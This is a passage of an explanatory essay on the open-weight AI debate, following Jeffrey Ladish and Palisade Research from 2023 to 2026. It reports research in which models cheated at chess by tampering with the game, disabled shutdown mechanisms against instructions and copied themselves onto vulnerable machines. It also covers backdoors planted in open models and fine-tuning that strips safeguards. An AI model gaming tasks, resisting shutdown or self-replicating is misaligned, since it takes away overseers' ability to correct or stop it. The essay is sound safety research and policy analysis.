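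Ladish also said that if thieves stole GPT-4, they could quickly launch a successful rival product, but the weights would help them only somewhat in training the next model, which would require engineers and the source code used for training. He thought source code was probably even more important to protect than weights, because the greatest danger comes from someone making a still more powerful system. Source code is also harder to protect, because the files are far smaller and many more employees need to read and edit them. Filan pointed out that a thief with only the code would still have to pay for an enormous amount of computing, whereas the weights already contain the results of that computing.

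This ranking matters for the argument about Meta because a company can publish weights and keep the training code private. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Llama as an open-weight model and reserves "open source" for projects such as EleutherAI's Pythia, which also publish training data and code. By Ladish's ranking, then, Meta's releases left out the part that would help a rival most. They still gave the rival a finished model to build on, which is more useful as models get better at programming and research.

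Some opponents dismiss existential risk entirely. Ladish described Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as thinking that people worried about it are "totally wrong". Anyone who agrees with LeCun need only discuss misuse, which the test proposed by Kapoor and colleagues covers.

### If others will steal the weights anyway

Zuckerberg also argued in the 2024 manifesto that closing off American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. In his view, if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the weights, while universities and start-ups would not.

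Ladish largely agreed about the facts. An interim RAND report had defined five levels of security, from basic precautions at level 1 to withstanding a determined attack by the most capable states at level 5. He placed the leading AI companies between levels 2 and 3 and called the situation "pretty dire". As a warning, he cited Lapsus$, a hacking group without state backing that had stolen valuable data from Nvidia and source code from Microsoft.

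But he concluded that companies should protect their weights better, which he thought was difficult and expensive but possible, since it needs no new field of science. Miotti was blunter, telling Time that Zuckerberg's answer to theft by hostile actors was "to just give it to them for free". A state that succeeds in stealing a model would have it either way. But that state has good reason not to share the model, while a public release also supplies every criminal group that could never have stolen it. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works as a reply to the fear of China but does little to address the other fears.

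It is also out of date. Of the ten open-weight releases that Lambert lists from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese companies and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. China no longer depends on Llama, if it ever did, and people who want a model without safeguards can start from a Chinese one. This lowers the marginal risk of any American release that is no stronger than what is already public, but not the total risk. It also makes a request to Meta alone, like the one Ladish's team made in 2023, less effective.

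### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Zuckerberg also argued that open models are safer against unintended harm because more people can examine and improve them, as has happened with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a mistake. Ladish recalled asking researchers who study the inside of models whether they understood these systems, and they answered, "No, definitely not." Outsiders can still test a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on safety and security is impossible without them. Ladish's team, for example, could remove Llama 2's safety training only because Meta had published the weights.

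The argument about power is harder to answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for all its users, while people with the weights can decide for themselves. Zuckerberg returned to this argument in August 2026, when Meta resumed open releases. In an essay quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, he called it "inherently problematic" to think that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in 2023 that closed developers have an equally obvious interest in stressing misuse.

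Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied to the essay by asking what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter. His question was about advanced AI in general, but it shows the difference between fearing that one company will control a technology and fearing that nobody will. Spreading the technology widely is a good remedy for the first danger but makes the second worse.

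Ladish discussed these questions most directly in public with Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023). Seger did not advocate unrestricted release. She had led a large report, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which also considers other ways of pursuing the aims of open source. In a separate interview with Filan that year, she objected to companies that publish a model and say they have "democratised" AI. The word can mean letting more people use AI, develop it, share in its profits or take part in decisions about it, and releasing weights mainly helps more people develop it. She said that wider access is good only if it benefits people, and that these aims can conflict. She gave the example of a public,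 democratic process that decides some high-risk models should stay closed, which would give people more say over AI but less access to it.

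## How has the position developed since 2023, and what does Ladish want done?

Ladish's claim about safeguards has not changed since he and his colleagues tested it on Llama 2. In April 2024 he told Filan that if someone has the weights, "any safe code that you've put in place can be easily removed", and Palisade made the same point about Llama 3 that July. The claim still holds for newer models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and got past the safeguards of every one, according to Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

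Palisade Research has also shown that a closed model can have the same weakness. In December 2024 it reported that a simple fine-tuning technique had stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o without making the model less capable. The technique had been public for a year and was still easy to use. This result is stronger than the one Ladish had recalled in the spring, in which a closed OpenAI model still refused most harmful requests after a little fine-tuning. A developer who sells fine-tuning can therefore lose much of the protection that comes from keeping the weights private, though OpenAI can still change or withdraw that service.

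### How much to publish about the method

In 2023 Ladish's team withheld its altered models, training examples and exact method. It thought the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make the point, and admitted that even these might inspire imitators.

Some readers of the forum where the team announced its results thought it should have published less. One had found the same weakness independently but kept quiet, believing it wrong to publicise a danger without offering a solution. Another belonged to a group that planned to take similar findings privately to politicians. A member of Ladish's team replied that he had asked quite a few people whether publishing would add to the danger, and that somebody had to show clearly that current safety training does not survive fine-tuning. Other groups published much the same finding that October, so withholding the team's results would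 have given little protection.

By April 2024 Ladish was more relaxed about describing how to remove safeguards. He told Filan that leaving out the details had been "a little intentional at the time", but that it now felt "pretty chill" because many people had removed safeguards and others had published methods. He then described the general approach in a sentence. Three months later, Palisade's paper on Llama 3 went further and named the three techniques it compared. Ladish's reason implies that a description does little harm if it adds nothing to what people can already find, which resembles the test that Kapoor and colleagues apply to models.

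### From phishing to losing control

Ladish's first public complaint about LLaMA, a tweet in March 2023 during the week of the leak, was about spam and phishing. By October his team was warning that if fine-tuning can remove a model's safety controls, releasing the weights of a model able to defeat all of humanity would almost guarantee a catastrophe. In 2024 Ladish called systems that improve themselves the most important part of the subject. His emphasis clearly changed, though the tweet is too short to show what else he was worried about at the time.

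Palisade's research moved in the same direction. In mid-2024 much of it still dealt with people using AI to deceive other people. In one demonstration, a system given a person's name found recordings of that person online and trained an imitation of their voice. A paper that June examined a different danger of open models: before passing a model on, someone could plant hidden behaviour in it that ordinary testing would not reveal.

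From 2025 Palisade concentrated on what AI systems do by themselves. It found that some models cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and that some disabled a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. These experiments test how models behave regardless of who holds the weights, but they bear on Ladish's argument because a model that resists shutdown is a bigger problem when its developer cannot switch off every copy.

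Palisade still did some work on misuse. With RAND, it tested whether an adversary could turn a language model into an assistant for a biology laboratory. The results, published in February 2025, suggested that more pre-training on biology texts was unlikely to help. Fine-tuning the model for the particular task and letting it do more computing before it answers probably would help, and anyone with the weights can do both.

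Palisade Research also needs open weights for its own work. In its plans for 2026, published in December 2025, Palisade said it was using open-weight models to read their reasoning directly and probe their internal workings. It wants the leading companies to give outsiders the same tools for closed models. Ladish's team had acknowledged this benefit of open weights in 2023, and it matters more to Palisade now that it studies what drives a model's behaviour.

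### What Ladish wants governments to do

The 2023 request to Meta was an appeal for voluntary action by one company. Speaking to Filan six months later, Ladish summed up existing AI governance as "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." He went much further than the earlier request: he wanted governments to decide in advance at what point developers must change how they work, and to make the change compulsory.

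Ladish would start with forecasts of when dangerous capabilities might arrive and how uncertain those dates are. Experts would then meet to agree on red lines, and they would have to include people who disagree with him, such as Yann LeCun. Governments would also need an off switch to use if a developer crossed a line. Ladish said he did not know where most of the lines should go, but that AI systems building a successor more than twice as good with no human help would clearly be going too far. He said developers should stop before that point, secure their systems and make a plan.

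Ladish thought that if the government shared his beliefs, it would already require every frontier developer to work in a very secure environment, report closely on its work, and operate more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology company. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, might be two years away or ten, and that even a 10% chance of two years justified drastic action to avoid stumbling into systems that nobody could control. He was less worried about narrower dangers, and thought society was "potentially pretty robust to a lot of things".

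This amounts to a legal capability threshold that has yet to be set. Ladish did not mention open weights in this part of the conversation, but a company that had to guard its models like nuclear weapons could hardly post them for anyone to download, so the requirement would in effect ban publishing the most capable models. Developers could presumably still release less capable ones, though Ladish did not indicate where he would draw the line. The threshold would have to be lower for published weights than for a closed model, because other people can keep improving a model after its release and the developer can no longer stop them.

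Ladish also wanted a measure of how well researchers understand a model, to use alongside tests of what it can do. A model might behave well in every test while hiding other aims. Researchers had told him that their tools were too weak even to define what understanding a model would mean, so he asked them to start with a bad measure, such as a list of questions they would have to be able to answer. He thought the public, including "a lot of people who are working on farms", also needed to follow these issues, because decisions about how much risk to accept should not be left to AI researchers.

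Palisade's formal proposals have been more modest. In July 2024 the NTIA, which belongs to the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead, as Public Knowledge summarised its report. That October Palisade commented on a rule from another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have made developers of powerful models report to the government. Palisade Research made five recommendations:

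- a protected or anonymous channel through which employees could report concerns
- quarterly government interviews with employees
- company forecasts of when security-relevant capabilities will arrive
- a short summary of each report that non-experts can read
- notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent implications for national defence

None of the five proposals would restrict the release of weights or require a developer to pass a test before release. The rule was about reporting, so this is weak evidence of what else Palisade might support. The proposals would help a government see danger coming but would not give it the emergency brake. The forecasts are close to what Ladish had described in April. In December 2025 Palisade said that the government had almost no ability to limit systems that might escape human control. It planned to help policymakers draft proposals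 so that these would be ready when needed, but did not say what they would contain.

### Models that copy themselves

Palisade chose self-replication as its next major focus for 2026 because a model that can spread by itself is much harder to shut down. It thought somebody might deliberately set an open-weight model spreading even before a model escaped from its developer.

In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that language models could copy themselves between test machines that it had deliberately left vulnerable. Agents running on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, broke into a machine and set up a working copy of themselves there. The copy could repeat the process on another machine. One Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts, while a smaller, newer one reached 33% and needed only one data-centre chip.

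The test also included closed models, which have no access to their own weights and so copied Qwen's. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. But Opus left behind a Qwen agent, which is much worse at breaking in, so the copying should slow down after the first step.

An agent that succeeds a third of the time needs about three targets for each new copy, and one that succeeds 6% of the time needs about seventeen. Both would probably need many more outside the laboratory, because few machines have both such easily exploited vulnerabilities and the hardware to run a large model, and their owners may notice the intrusion. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model could spread widely today. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that open weights give any capable agent something to copy. An agent would have to steal a closed model's weights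 before it could spread the model.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

Ladish's team addressed its request to Meta because Meta had published the best open model of 2023. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within ten days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Lambert lists Kimi K3 among the key open-weight models, along with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking.

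Meta itself now releases the weights of some models and withholds others. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Bender (2026) complained in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* that Zuckerberg had called this approach a mistake two years earlier. Muse Glimmer, however, is an open model small enough to run on a personal device.

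Keeping a flagship closed while publishing a smaller model is close to what Ladish's team wanted, though there is no sign that the team's work influenced the decision. The request did not define "powerful", so it is unclear whether the term covers Muse Glimmer, which is almost certainly more capable than the Llama 2 models that prompted the request.

The technical argument applies to Kimi K3 as it did to Llama 2, but an American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, so only worldwide coordination would now be enough for open weights. Ladish saw part of this problem in 2024, when he told Filan that with so many developers moving so fast, people would have to coordinate "as the United States, or as the world" on when to build the most powerful systems and how much risk to take.

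### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, after reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed. Meta was among the first to sign, and Axios (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter argued that open weights widen access and increase competition, and that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe" because such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. But it did not ask companies to publish everything, and as Hiscott and Hendrycks note, it would reserve the most capable models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised open models for the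 rest.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He agreed with Ladish's basic point about safeguards on published models, but thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

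Amodei rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry was biology, where, like Miotti, he expected defence to take far longer than attack. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest, and he acknowledged in his post that people had accused the company of protecting its business. He accepted that the tests would have to be global to work, and hoped China would see its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

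Ladish does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter, Kimi K3, DeepSeek, gpt-oss or SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models. His views on them are unknown, and his former job at Anthropic does not show whether he agrees with Amodei.

The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. If so, the programme omits the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.
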